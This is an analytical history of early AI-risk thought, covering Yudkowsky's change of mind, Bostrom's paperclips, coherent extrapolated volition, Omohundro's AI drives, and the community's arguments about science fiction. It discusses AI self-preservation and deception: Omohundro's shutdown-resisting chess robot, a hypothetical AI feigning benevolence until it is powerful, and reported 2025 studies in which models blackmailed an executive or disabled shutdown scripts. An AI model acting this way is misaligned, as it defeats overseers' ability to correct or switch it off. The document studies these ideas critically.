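Yudkowsky later adopted a position close to the one he had attacked. He disowned parts of his 2001 theory within a few years, but he hoped for much longer that someone would build a Friendly AI first. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to training large new AI systems. That year the institute, by then called MIRI, turned mainly to policy and public communication. In January 2024 it said it wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems much better. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which "it" means a superintelligence built with anything like current methods.

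The new policy follows from his old way of comparing risks once the numbers change. In 2001 he preferred a moderate risk to an unlikely escape. Suppose instead, again for illustration, that going ahead carries a 95 per cent risk of extinction and that a failed ban would leave this risk unchanged. A ban with a 5 per cent chance of success would then reduce the total risk to about 90 per cent, so it would be worth trying.

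Yudkowsky's old political objection is harder to answer. An agreement among governments requires the "we" that he said did not exist, and no one has carried out the trial run he proposed, abolishing nuclear weapons. Hardware does favour the later view, because in the 2020s companies trained the most capable systems in enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find far more easily than a hacker's basement. But this helps only as long as training needs so much hardware, and in 2001 Yudkowsky expected that requirement to keep falling.

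## How the case became a warning, 2002 to 2008

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected that making an AI Friendly would take a small fraction of the effort of building one. By 2006 he was warning that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity unless its designers first solved a problem that nobody knew how to solve. He had not given up on building one, and Nick Bostrom, who supplied some of the warning's main arguments, still thought humanity should build a superintelligence as soon as it could do so carefully.

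### Yudkowsky's change of mind

As a teenager in 1997, Yudkowsky had argued that a superintelligence would be moral. He reasoned that if some things really are right and others wrong, a mind far cleverer than ours would find out which. If nothing is right or wrong, a world in which the machine kills everyone is no worse than this one. Either way, he saw no reason to hold back from building it. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of autobiographical posts, he called this a "mysterious view of morality" and an embarrassing error, because a machine could work out exactly what people mean by "right" and have no inclination to do it.

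He had dropped this argument by 2001, but according to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another post in the series, he still thought of Friendliness as a precaution, a reason to choose a design known to be safe over one whose safety was uncertain. *Creating Friendly AI* had described a machine that takes the solar system apart to build computers, but he was unsure whether a superintelligence could spend its whole future making something as pointless as paperclips.

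In 2002 a reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's paper on how to build a mind, described an AI whose mind looked a lot like a human's. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind might be possible in theory but was probably too difficult to build, because engineers wouldn't understand it as they put it together. He later decided this was an excuse. He wrote that people who don't understand flight think a flying machine needs feathers because they can't imagine anything but a bird.

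He admitted with some embarrassment that a science-fiction story he was trying to write had changed his mind. In the story, a physical effect forced a particular outcome, and therefore forced whatever earlier events would lead to it. The effect had no thoughts and hadn't evolved. Until then he had contrasted human intelligence with natural selection, and now he had a third thing that produced unlikely results. He called all three optimisation processes, meaning that they steer the future into a small part of what is possible.

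This mattered because the word "goal" had been misleading him. People who talk about an AI's goals easily imagine the AI wondering whether its goals are wise, or realising that its programmers meant something else. Neither makes sense for a process that only steers. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model that predicts the results of actions, joined to a utility function that scores every possible outcome. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer toward different outcomes just as effectively. Looking back, he concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and filled the universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers and stored energy, with nothing to use them for.

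*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* places this look back in late 2002. The dates are uncertain because Yudkowsky wrote these accounts years later and said that he couldn't bear to reread his old work and was unsure of the order of events. One reader remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. But his papers from 2004 onwards confirm that he had changed his mind, and they use the new vocabulary throughout.

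### Bostrom's two papers

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks defined the kind of disaster that the warning was about. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) summarizes an existential catastrophe as one that permanently ends intelligent life that began on Earth or destroys part of its potential. A machine could therefore cause an existential catastrophe while keeping everyone alive, if it shut off most of what humanity might have become. Because the loss is permanent, nobody can learn from the first such catastrophe how to avoid another.

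The paperclips come from Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team makes a mistake and builds a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The example rests on four claims:

- A superintelligence would be better at research than people, so it would quickly develop any technology we can foresee, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power.
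- The last stage could be fast. Bostrom thought it much harder to reach human-level AI than to get from there to superintelligence, which might take days rather than years.
- The machine's motives need not resemble ours. People rarely make willing slaves, but an AI could want nothing except to serve humanity, or nothing except paperclips.
- A machine with a clear top goal will not choose to give it up.

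Bostrom meant the last of these to be reassuring. He wrote that a friend who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you is not really your friend, and that an AI that starts out friendly will likewise want to stay friendly. But the same argument applies to an AI whose goal is paperclips, or the green cars in Yudkowsky's 2001 example, so a mistake in the original design becomes permanent once the machine is too powerful to stop.

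Bostrom limited the argument to machines with "a clearly identified top goal", and acknowledged that people, with their competing drives, may not have one. He saw this as a reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit goal. Developers train today's language models without writing a top goal into them, so applying either Bostrom's reassurance or the threat to these models requires a further argument that training produces something like a top goal.

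Two other dangers in the paper have attracted less attention than the paperclips. The builders might make the machine serve only themselves, or the machine might create a future that looks good to us now but lacks something essential. To avoid the second danger, Bostrom suggested asking the superintelligence what we would have wanted if we had thought about it for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence.

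Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built a superintelligence, "with great care, as soon as possible". Like Yudkowsky in 2001, he wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, so that people would not have to survive both dangers in turn. If nanotechnology carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction and superintelligence 20 per cent, for example, the total risk would be 20 per cent with superintelligence first and 28 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) with nanotechnology first. But if researchers used the extra years to cut the risk from superintelligence to 10 per cent, waiting would be slightly safer, with a total risk of 19 per cent. His conclusion therefore depends on how much safer people could make superintelligence by waiting, which he did not estimate.

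### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided the work of Friendly AI into three problems. He thought keeping an AI's aim constant while it rewrote itself was relatively straightforward in theory. Choosing something nice for it to do was harder, he thought, and the hardest problem was finding any way to specify an aim that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species".

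He gave two examples of how a specification could go wrong. If programmers built an AI to value a reward that users give by pressing a button when it pleases them, the AI might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward. If they trained an AI to make people smile, it might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

In the second case the programmers reward the AI when it produces smiles, without ever asking for smiley faces. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Its behaviour fits the goal they intended, "make people happy", but it also fits "make more things shaped like a smile", and the training doesn't favour the first. The difference shows only when the machine is powerful enough to make the shapes directly. Yudkowsky used the example in a 2006 paper to criticise Bill Hibbard, who had proposed training machines to recognise happiness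 in faces and voices and building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotion. Hibbard replied that the criticism misunderstood his proposal.

Most of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is about the middle problem, what a Friendly AI should do, though Yudkowsky warned that arguing about this before solving the hardest problem was like planning the victory party before the revolution. He started with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Volition is harder to work out for harder questions. Even if Fred has never heard of computers, he would still object if someone built an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips.

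Yudkowsky's proposal was to have the first superintelligence work out the volition of humanity as a whole and act on it. In outline, it would do the following:

1. Study people, perhaps down to the state of their brains, in enough detail to predict how their wishes would change.
2. Predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the person they wished to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also wishes he were free of hatred, the wish to kill doesn't count.
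3. Include the effect people would have on one another, since nobody grows up alone in a padded cell.
4. Estimate how reliable each prediction is. Yudkowsky used "spread" for unpredictability, "muddle" for self-contradiction, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.
5. Look for wishes that agree. This is not a majority vote, since a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent.
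6. Act where there is enough agreement, requiring much less of it to prevent something than to bring something about.
7. If the predictions are too chaotic, don't guess. The AI should leave the problem and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

The result could also include a wish to change the procedure itself, or to replace it with something else.

The sixth step is a sensible safeguard. Yudkowsky imagined that our distant future selves might value cheesecake enormously for reasons we couldn't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

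Yudkowsky called the central procedure "something complicated" and didn't say how to write it, so the proposal describes what a program should achieve but not how to build it. Someone must also decide in advance what counts as knowing more or growing up together, and different decisions might lead to different volitions. He wanted people's extrapolated wishes to settle this too, but a program needs some initial method of extrapolating before it can work out what those wishes are. He knew the idea was open to abuse. A politician who claims to know what Fred really wants, over Fred's own protests, is usually dangerous, and Yudkowsky said people should not treat each other this way.

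The proposal was still a large change from 2001, when he had thought that programmers mainly needed to give an AI a good source of moral understanding and enough humility to correct itself. He now listed several ways that programmers could easily exterminate humanity by accident. One was to try things until a few worked, without understanding why, and combine them into a self-improving machine.

### The space of possible minds

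Yudkowsky drafted a chapter in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection Bostrom co-edited, which was published in 2008. The chapter is mostly about why people misjudge AI. He began it by writing that the greatest danger of AI was that people "conclude too early that they understand it". As of January 2006, he had found no major works on the subject to cite.

He began by explaining why people find anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in things that aren't human, so natural. If an adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection would hardly favour the adaptation. Complex adaptations can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone in a species has the parts. So people share almost all their mental machinery and tend to notice only their small differences. For most of our history,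 putting yourself in someone else's place was a good way to predict any intelligent being you met.

Yudkowsky concluded from a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil that people who sincerely believe an AI would be unlike a human still picture it as one. Participants said they believed that God could be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they had him do one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. They made the same mistake, though less often.

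He then asked readers to imagine a map of all possible minds, with humanity as a tiny dot inside a slightly larger dot for all life on Earth. He wrote that two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. This is a good argument against assuming that an AI will be like us, but it doesn't show that most AIs would be dangerous. Engineers don't pick minds at random from the map, so we can infer little from the number of bad designs about how often people would build one. Yudkowsky himself warned readers against making claims about all possible minds. The task, he wrote, was to choose one powerful optimisation process whose good effects people could justifiably predict.

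Yudkowsky used the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for the error of assuming that an AI would do something because it could. In his example, someone reasons that cleverer beings can bake bigger cheesecakes, so a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city, and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This overlooks whether the superintelligence would want to bake them. Yudkowsky saw the same error in optimists who expected AI to cure diseases, pessimists who said that an AI would kill everyone because it could, and people who said Friendly AI was impossible because a machine could rewrite any restriction in its code. He accepted that an AI might be able to change its own goals, but argued that a Friendly AI would refuse to, just as he would refuse to knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder.

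To avoid the cheesecake error, a pessimist needs an argument about motive. Yudkowsky repeated his 2001 argument that an AI could kill people without hostility, because it had another use for the atoms in their bodies.

### The tanks

The chapter distinguished two ways well-meaning programmers could fail. In a philosophical failure, they build what they intended, but it is the wrong thing to build. Yudkowsky's example was an AI programmed to bring about communism, or any other political system its makers believed in, which would keep doing so even after it became clear that people were no happier. In a technical failure, the program does not do what its makers think it does, which he illustrated with a story about tanks.

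The US Army wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half perfectly. But when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the trees alone on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

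Yudkowsky added in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal, and it probably is. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces versions of it back to 1992, and the details vary widely. In some, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones. In others, it relies on the angle of the shadows or on a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The likely origin is a comment the computer scientist Edward Fredkin made after a talk about an early network at a conference in the 1960s. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* quotes an e-mail in which Fredkin says the story comes from him. He recalls saying that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one. The investigation concludes that the researchers had chosen their pictures in a way that avoided this problem.

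There probably was a network, and someone suggested that it might be detecting the weather, but no one has found a failed army project. The story was an awkward example for a writer who objected to using stories as evidence. His point doesn't depend on it, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. In 2016, for example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a program that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice.

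The tank story also makes the danger seem milder than the one Yudkowsky had in mind, because the Pentagon could test the network and send it back. He expected a superintelligence to pass its tests while it was weaker than its programmers and fail afterwards, when they could no longer change it. He had heard the objection that such a machine would surely know what its programmers meant. He thought it might, but that it would act on that knowledge only if they had succeeded in making their intentions part of its goals.

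### The nuclear pile

Whether programmers would have time to correct a mistake depended on how fast the machine improved, and Yudkowsky relied on an analogy with the first nuclear reactor to discuss this. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". In 1942, in a court under a Chicago sports stadium, Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of uranium and graphite into a pile. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The important number was *k*, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers, and it did so on 2 December.

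Yudkowsky compared a pile with a *k* of 0.9994 to one with a *k* of 1.0006, and suggested treating self-improvement in the same way, with *k* as the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. The difference looks negligible, but the arithmetic shows why it matters:

- At 0.9994, one improvement leads to 0.9994 more, then 0.9994², and so on. The total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667 improvements, and then the process dies out.
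- At 1.0006, each generation is slightly larger than the last. It takes about 1,155 generations to double, and the process then goes on doubling for as long as *k* stays the same.

After 10,000 generations, the first process has shrunk to about 0.25% of its starting rate, and the second has grown about 400-fold. The radioactivity in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes. He let the pile run for 28 minutes, or fourteen doublings, and the radioactivity rose about 16,000-fold.

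Yudkowsky drew two lessons. The first was that slow research can still produce a fast machine, since the physicists took years to build the pile but the reaction ran at the speed of neutrons. The second was that steady work can produce a sudden change, since the team added the last layer of the pile no faster than the others.

The analogy shows that a jump is possible, but nobody had measured *k* for an AI, or even shown that a single number describes it. An AI's *k* could also fall, because researchers usually make the easiest improvements first, whereas Fermi's short experiment used up almost none of the uranium. If *k* starts at 1.0006 but drops by one millionth with each generation, it falls below 1 after 600 generations, when the rate of improvement has grown by only about a fifth. In 2008 Robin Hanson disputed that a sudden jump was likely. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky,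 2013) still listed the returns on such self-improvement among the open questions.

He also now uses the pile to make a different point. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, emphasises that Fermi understood the reaction beforehand. If *k* had risen another 0.65 per cent, the pile would have exploded, and Fermi knew to stop well short of that. The article argues that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well.

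### Omohundro's chess robot

Yudkowsky had noted in 2001 that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final one. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued the point in much more detail. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines a drive as a tendency that a sufficiently advanced AI will have "unless explicitly counteracted". He presented the paper that March at a conference on general AI in Memphis, to people trying to build it. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess and which ends up behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

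He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal and however its makers built it. The drives then follow from asking what would help:

- The robot will want to improve itself, because better software means better chess from then on. If its makers bar it from its own code, it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve, for example by building another machine to do the forbidden work.
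- It will want to make its goals clear and consistent.
- It will want to keep its goals, because a future version that cared about something else would win fewer games.
- It will protect itself, because it can't play chess if someone has switched it off.
- It will want more space, time, energy and matter, which are useful for almost any goal, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

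Omohundro's argument for consistency comes from economics. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Memphis, you would pay to go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, where you would have less money than when you left. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that agents who avoid such traps behave as if they were maximising the average value of some utility function. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them before anyone could exploit them.

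An example with made-up numbers shows why the robot would protect itself. Its owner plans to switch it off tonight, after it has won ten more games. If it stays on, it will win 10,000. Suppose it can spend the evening trying to prevent the shutdown instead of playing, with a 1 per cent chance of success. Resisting would win it 100 games on average, and playing on would win it ten, so it resists. But if its makers had told it to count only the games it wins before midnight, it would gain nothing by resisting, and it would play chess until the owner switched it off. The drive to protect itself depends on having a long-term goal as well as intelligence.

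Omohundro acknowledged three exceptions to the drive to preserve goals. A machine might have a strange goal that refers to its own goals, or might delete parts of a very large utility function to save space. The third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is that a machine might give itself a real desire for revenge and let its rivals see it, to deter them from attacking. A vengeful AI could therefore arise without evolution, which Yudkowsky had thought very unlikely in 2001.

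Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), who were sympathetic to the argument, gave the most useful early assessment of it in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They considered it nearly certain that an AI could develop these drives, but found several unstated assumptions in the claim that it very probably would. Many people turn down power, and some avoid becoming more rational, so one has to explain why a machine would be different. People are also inconsistent but rarely lose much money by it, so an AI might see little to gain from perfect consistency. It might even see a danger, because an agent that maximises a utility function will sacrifice anything the function leaves out. They also noted that a machine's desire for resources is a problem only if it is strong enough to make the machine harm people. They still thought Omohundro's model was useful, much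 as supply and demand curves are in economics, because designers could explain how their own machines would differ from it.

### The argument in full

No single text from these years sets out the whole argument in order. The closest is the institute's own summary, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which dismisses robot rebellions as science fiction and bases the danger on competition for resources. Put together from all of them, it runs as follows:

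1. People can build machines far more intelligent than themselves. The writers inherited this from Good and mostly assumed it. Progress in AI tests it gradually.
2. The last stage may be too fast for people to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued for this by analogy and from the speed of computers. Researchers can test part of it by measuring how much AI speeds up AI research.
3. Great intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. This is the best-argued step, and the one on which Yudkowsky had reversed himself. Researchers can test it on a small scale by training similar machines for different purposes.
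4. A very capable machine will pursue some goal consistently and over a long period. Omohundro argued for the consistency but largely assumed that the goal would have no time limit. Both are testable in machines that exist.
5. Whatever the goal, the machine will tend to protect itself, keep its goal and gather resources. Omohundro argued for this, and it is testable too.
6. Those resources include ones that people need to live. Given a powerful enough machine with no concern for people, this hardly needs an argument.
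7. Programmers will probably fail to give the machine goals that protect people unless they first find a much better method. The smiley faces and paperclips show how they could fail. They don't show how often they would, and this was largely an assumption.
8. The failure will stay hidden until it is too late. The argument from changed circumstances supports this, and Yudkowsky and colleagues added that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful. Researchers can look for such pretence in weaker machines, but no test on a weak machine can fully settle how a much stronger one will behave.

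If all eight steps are true, almost any superintelligence built without the missing method would be lethal. How likely that is depends on the weaker steps. If each were 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 43 per cent likely, which is enough to justify a warning but far from near certainty.

Researchers had no machine on which to test the fifth step in 2008, but by 2025 they did. Researchers at Anthropic gave sixteen language models from several companies control of e-mail accounts at fictional firms. When the models read that an executive planned to replace them, many tried to blackmail him with a secret they had found in his messages. The research group Palisade found that some models disabled a script that would have shut them down partway through a series of maths problems. Occasionally they did so even when told to let the shutdown happen.

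These results fit Omohundro's prediction, and solving maths problems is about as harmless a goal as playing chess. But the Anthropic researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. The models had also learned from human writing, which includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. They may therefore have been imitating characters like HAL rather than working out that a machine has to stay on to finish its task.

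## How the community used and resisted science fiction

In May 2004 the Singularity Institute was planning a website campaign around the Hollywood film *I, Robot*, which was due in American cinemas on 16 July. An advance notice, which a blogger reposted as *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), asked volunteers to help with the campaign, which had the same name. Over the next decade the institute's members often told people not to think about AI through films, but they also read a great deal of science fiction, wrote some themselves and found donors among its readers.

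### 3 Laws Unsafe

The institute presented the campaign as a continuation of Isaac Asimov's work. Asimov had written many stories about the failures of his Three Laws of Robotics, and the institute wanted to continue "deconstructing" them. It hoped to get people thinking critically and technically about whether such rules could make a machine moral.

The site opened the day before the film. In the press release *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, Emerson (2004) promised articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog about the film and the Laws, a free newsletter and a reading list. He called the film "a wonderful chance" to interest more people in the dangers and promise of AI. He thought the constraints it portrayed were an extremely dangerous approach to moral AI, and contrasted them with the institute's plan for "a mind that is humane in nature".

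Yudkowsky explained the word "humane" in his article for the site, "Why We Need Friendly AI". Evolution gave people compassion, a sense of fun and the wish to be better, but also hatred and revenge. He called all of these human, but only the first group humane. According to his 2001 argument, an AI would have neither group by default, and a list of prohibitions would not make it humane.

Emerson's announcement appeared on the popular blog Boing Boing on the day of the film's release, and the Foresight Institute's website posted it under the title *Singularity Institute on "3 Laws"*. On the discussion site Physics Forums, the user Ontoplankton recommended the campaign's articles and asked for opinions. The liveliest response came on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, where Rob Carr's review *I, Robot Hits the Theaters* drew more than 600 comments. One commenter mocked the campaign's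 request that filmgoers print flyers and hand them out at the cinema. He wrote, "You'll look K3WL handing out AI flyers!" and imagined trying to get a date by offering to discuss the ethics of AI over coffee.

Other Slashdot readers made their own case against the Laws:

- Two children could keep a robot in limbo for hours by telling it to pick up a broom and then telling it not to.
- A robot outside a burning building may not know whether anyone is still inside, so it can't tell whether the First Law requires it to go in.
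- A robot that may not let people come to harm would take away their power saws and car keys and treat them like five-year-olds. It would also need some standard of mental harm, and cultures disagree about that.
- If programmers can't write a secure e-mail program, they are unlikely to write a flawless First Law.
- Armies would be among the keenest buyers of capable robots, and would want them without the First Law.

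An article from Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, also notes that much of the money for robotics comes from a military that explicitly wants robots able to kill.

Most of these objections would apply to a robot of ordinary intelligence. A superintelligence would also look for a way round the rules, as Stephen Omohundro's chess robot would. This objection came up on LessWrong in *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* The person who asked the question, no later than March 2011, had skimmed Omohundro's paper on AI drives and Yudkowsky's major articles for a rebuttal of such rules and found none. According to the post, many people still believed in the rules.

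This suggests that the campaign had little lasting effect, even among people who followed the institute's work. The institute doesn't seem to have published visitor numbers or poll results. Its fundraising drive for Yudkowsky's salary began that same July, but no surviving record connects the donations with the film. Several readers in the Slashdot discussion already knew that Asimov had designed the Laws to go wrong, which suggests that the people most likely to visit the site were often those who least needed persuading.

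### Stories as evidence

By 2007 Yudkowsky was less willing to start from films. He wrote that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first response was a reference to *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. In his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he objected to treating events in a story as though someone had observed them.

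His first argument was that stories leave out probabilities. A forecaster can say "I don't know" or assign probabilities to several outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one. He illustrated this with a scene in which a hero enters an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. Storytellers also choose what is fun to watch. He quoted Nick Bostrom's question about when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than humans successfully fighting off robot warriors, but dull to watch.

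Yudkowsky also argued that a vivid story lets people skip the hardest part of thinking about the future, which is finding the possibilities worth considering. He measured this in bits, where each bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a claim. If a claim as detailed as the plot of *The Matrix* starts with odds of one in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>30</sup>, then 98 bits of evidence still leave the odds at four to one against it, but nine more bits make it over 99 per cent likely. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the claim worth discussing, a step people skip when they begin by asking whether machines will put us in pods.

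His third argument was that science fiction sets the terms of the debate. *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies and a long war, so people ask who will win and who deserves to, rather than how many kinds of mind an AI could have or how much depends on the way people build the first one. Journalists would ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which he compared to asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich.

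He didn't think audiences literally believed the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in *Terminator 2*. But people would ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if asking about a real war on another planet. *Star Trek*'s Borg, cold cyborgs in black, had a similar effect on discussions of connecting brains to computers. He called this forming a stereotype on no evidence, since nobody has met a Borg.

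Yudkowsky had caught himself doing the same thing. During a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, as a sign that brain implants might not make people much more powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a fictional character's abilities.

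The argument about probabilities is sound, but it applies equally to the institute's own examples. Nobody has observed a machine turning the solar system into paperclips or tiny smiley faces. These examples are useful only if readers take them as illustrations of an argument about goals. A reader who remembers the paperclips but forgets the argument has made the same mistake as one who remembers Skynet. The essay's psychological argument is less well supported. Yudkowsky relied partly on experiments in which a glimpse of one word changed people's judgements, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known results of this type. His claim that people easily recall film disasters without believing in them has better support, because the students in the Budapest interviews described earlier did this.

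### Replies to the essay

Wei Dai, a programmer and a regular on LessWrong, replied in January 2010 with "Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight". He accepted that a novel is hardly evidence of anything, but thought it could give readers ideas they would not otherwise have had. His example was Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which researchers wake a malevolent superintelligence in an ancient archive and it destroys civilisations. He credited the book with showing him that a Singularity was possible, that it could go badly, and that people might be able to influence how it went.

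Yudkowsky's reasoning supports this reply. If the difficult step is finding a possibility worth considering, a novel that supplies a good one saves the reader a lot of work, though the reader still has to check it. Yudkowsky had benefited in a similar way when a story he was trying to write in 2002 changed his view of what an AI would be. But a novel can just as easily supply a bad idea and make it equally vivid.

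In 2022, a user called skluug posted a more direct challenge on the forum of the effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Skluug argued that the danger from AI really is like *Terminator*, and that people who worry about it should stop denying this. Skluug reduced the case for concern to the claims that people may eventually build machines more powerful than themselves and that those machines may not share our goals. Skluug thought both claims were plausible enough to explain why there are so many stories about rogue machines, and therefore saw no sense in beginning a conversation by telling people that the one picture they had was wrong.

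The post also corrected a common complaint about the film. In a 2021 podcast, the journalist Kelsey Piper had mocked the idea of robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity". Skynet attacks people because they threaten it, not because it loathes them, which is close to Omohundro's argument about self-protection. Skluug suggested that critics were confusing *Terminator* with *The Matrix*, in which a machine makes a speech comparing humanity to a disease.

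Skluug conceded that the time travel in *Terminator* is silly and that a real superintelligence would not fight a roughly even war for decades, but concluded that reality would therefore be worse. Skluug added that fiction can help a cause. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risks, has noted that the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* coincided with growing political support for tracking asteroids. That support also followed a comet's collision with Jupiter, so the films can't explain all of it.

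Readers of the post replied that the films spend a few minutes on Skynet's motives and hours on people beating robots. An audience could easily conclude that only machines with bodies are dangerous and that brave people can win. Skluug was right about the motive, but that answers only part of Yudkowsky's essay. A film can portray a machine's motives correctly and still lead people to ask how to win the war when they should be asking how to avoid building the machine.

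### What they read and wrote

The reading list in *Creating Friendly AI* recommended fiction by Vinge, Greg Egan, James P. Hogan and Stanisław Lem, who had thought harder about artificial minds than most film-makers. In Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), people on the Moon ask a computer system to clear a ridge. The system bombards the ridge using a launcher meant for shipping ore, and nearly kills the people working there. Scientists then install a more advanced machine on a space station and attack it to find out whether they could still switch such a machine off. The ridge accident is an example of what Yudkowsky later called the golemic problem.

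Yudkowsky's own stories mostly began as arguments. In "That Alien Message" (2008), humanity discovers that its universe is a simulation run by beings who think far more slowly than people. From a few images, people work out the physics of the outside world, then persuade the beings to mix some chemicals, which gives humanity a foothold there. Vinge had asked readers in 1993 to imagine being a fast-thinking prisoner, and Yudkowsky turned that idea into a plot.

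In Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), an AI with almost the right goals tries to make people happy by moving the men to Mars and the women to Venus and giving everyone an ideal artificial companion. Nearly everyone is appalled. In "Three Worlds Collide", a novella from the same year, a human crew meets one species that eats most of its own children and another that wants to abolish all pain, including humanity's. Each species considers the others monstrous, and none can persuade the others to change their values. The story makes it easier to imagine an intelligent being with values unlike ours, but it shows only the minds that Yudkowsky chose to invent.

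His most popular work had almost nothing to do with AI. He began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online in February 2010 and finished it five years later, at more than 600,000 words. In this version, Harry's adoptive father is a scientist. Harry arrives at the school of magic knowing about experimental design and biases in human judgement, and he tests spells to find out how they work. The story advertised LessWrong and made its ideas entertaining to people who would not have read an essay on probability.

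The story also brought in money from the four larger donors who had discovered the institute through it. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risks, recommended a $28,000 grant to give printed copies to winners of mathematical olympiads.

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* teaches a way of thinking and makes no forecast, so it doesn't obviously violate Yudkowsky's rule against using fiction as evidence. But it has a milder version of the same problem. When Harry tests a hypothesis, Yudkowsky decides the result, which can make clever reasoning look more reliable than it is in a laboratory.

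### An unflattering portrait

Greg Egan, whom the community admired, parodied it in his novel *Zendegi* (2010). The book is mostly about an Iranian scientist, virtual reality and a dying man who wants to leave a copy of part of his mind to his son. Early in the book, Nate Caplan, a rich young man who boasts of his IQ, asks the scientist to make him the first person she uploads to a computer. A billionaire later leaves his fortune to the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, which plans to build an AI that will design its own successor, and so on until a godlike being emerges within weeks or even hours. The novel also includes a website called Overpowering Falsehood, which resembles Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky first published his essays on rationality.

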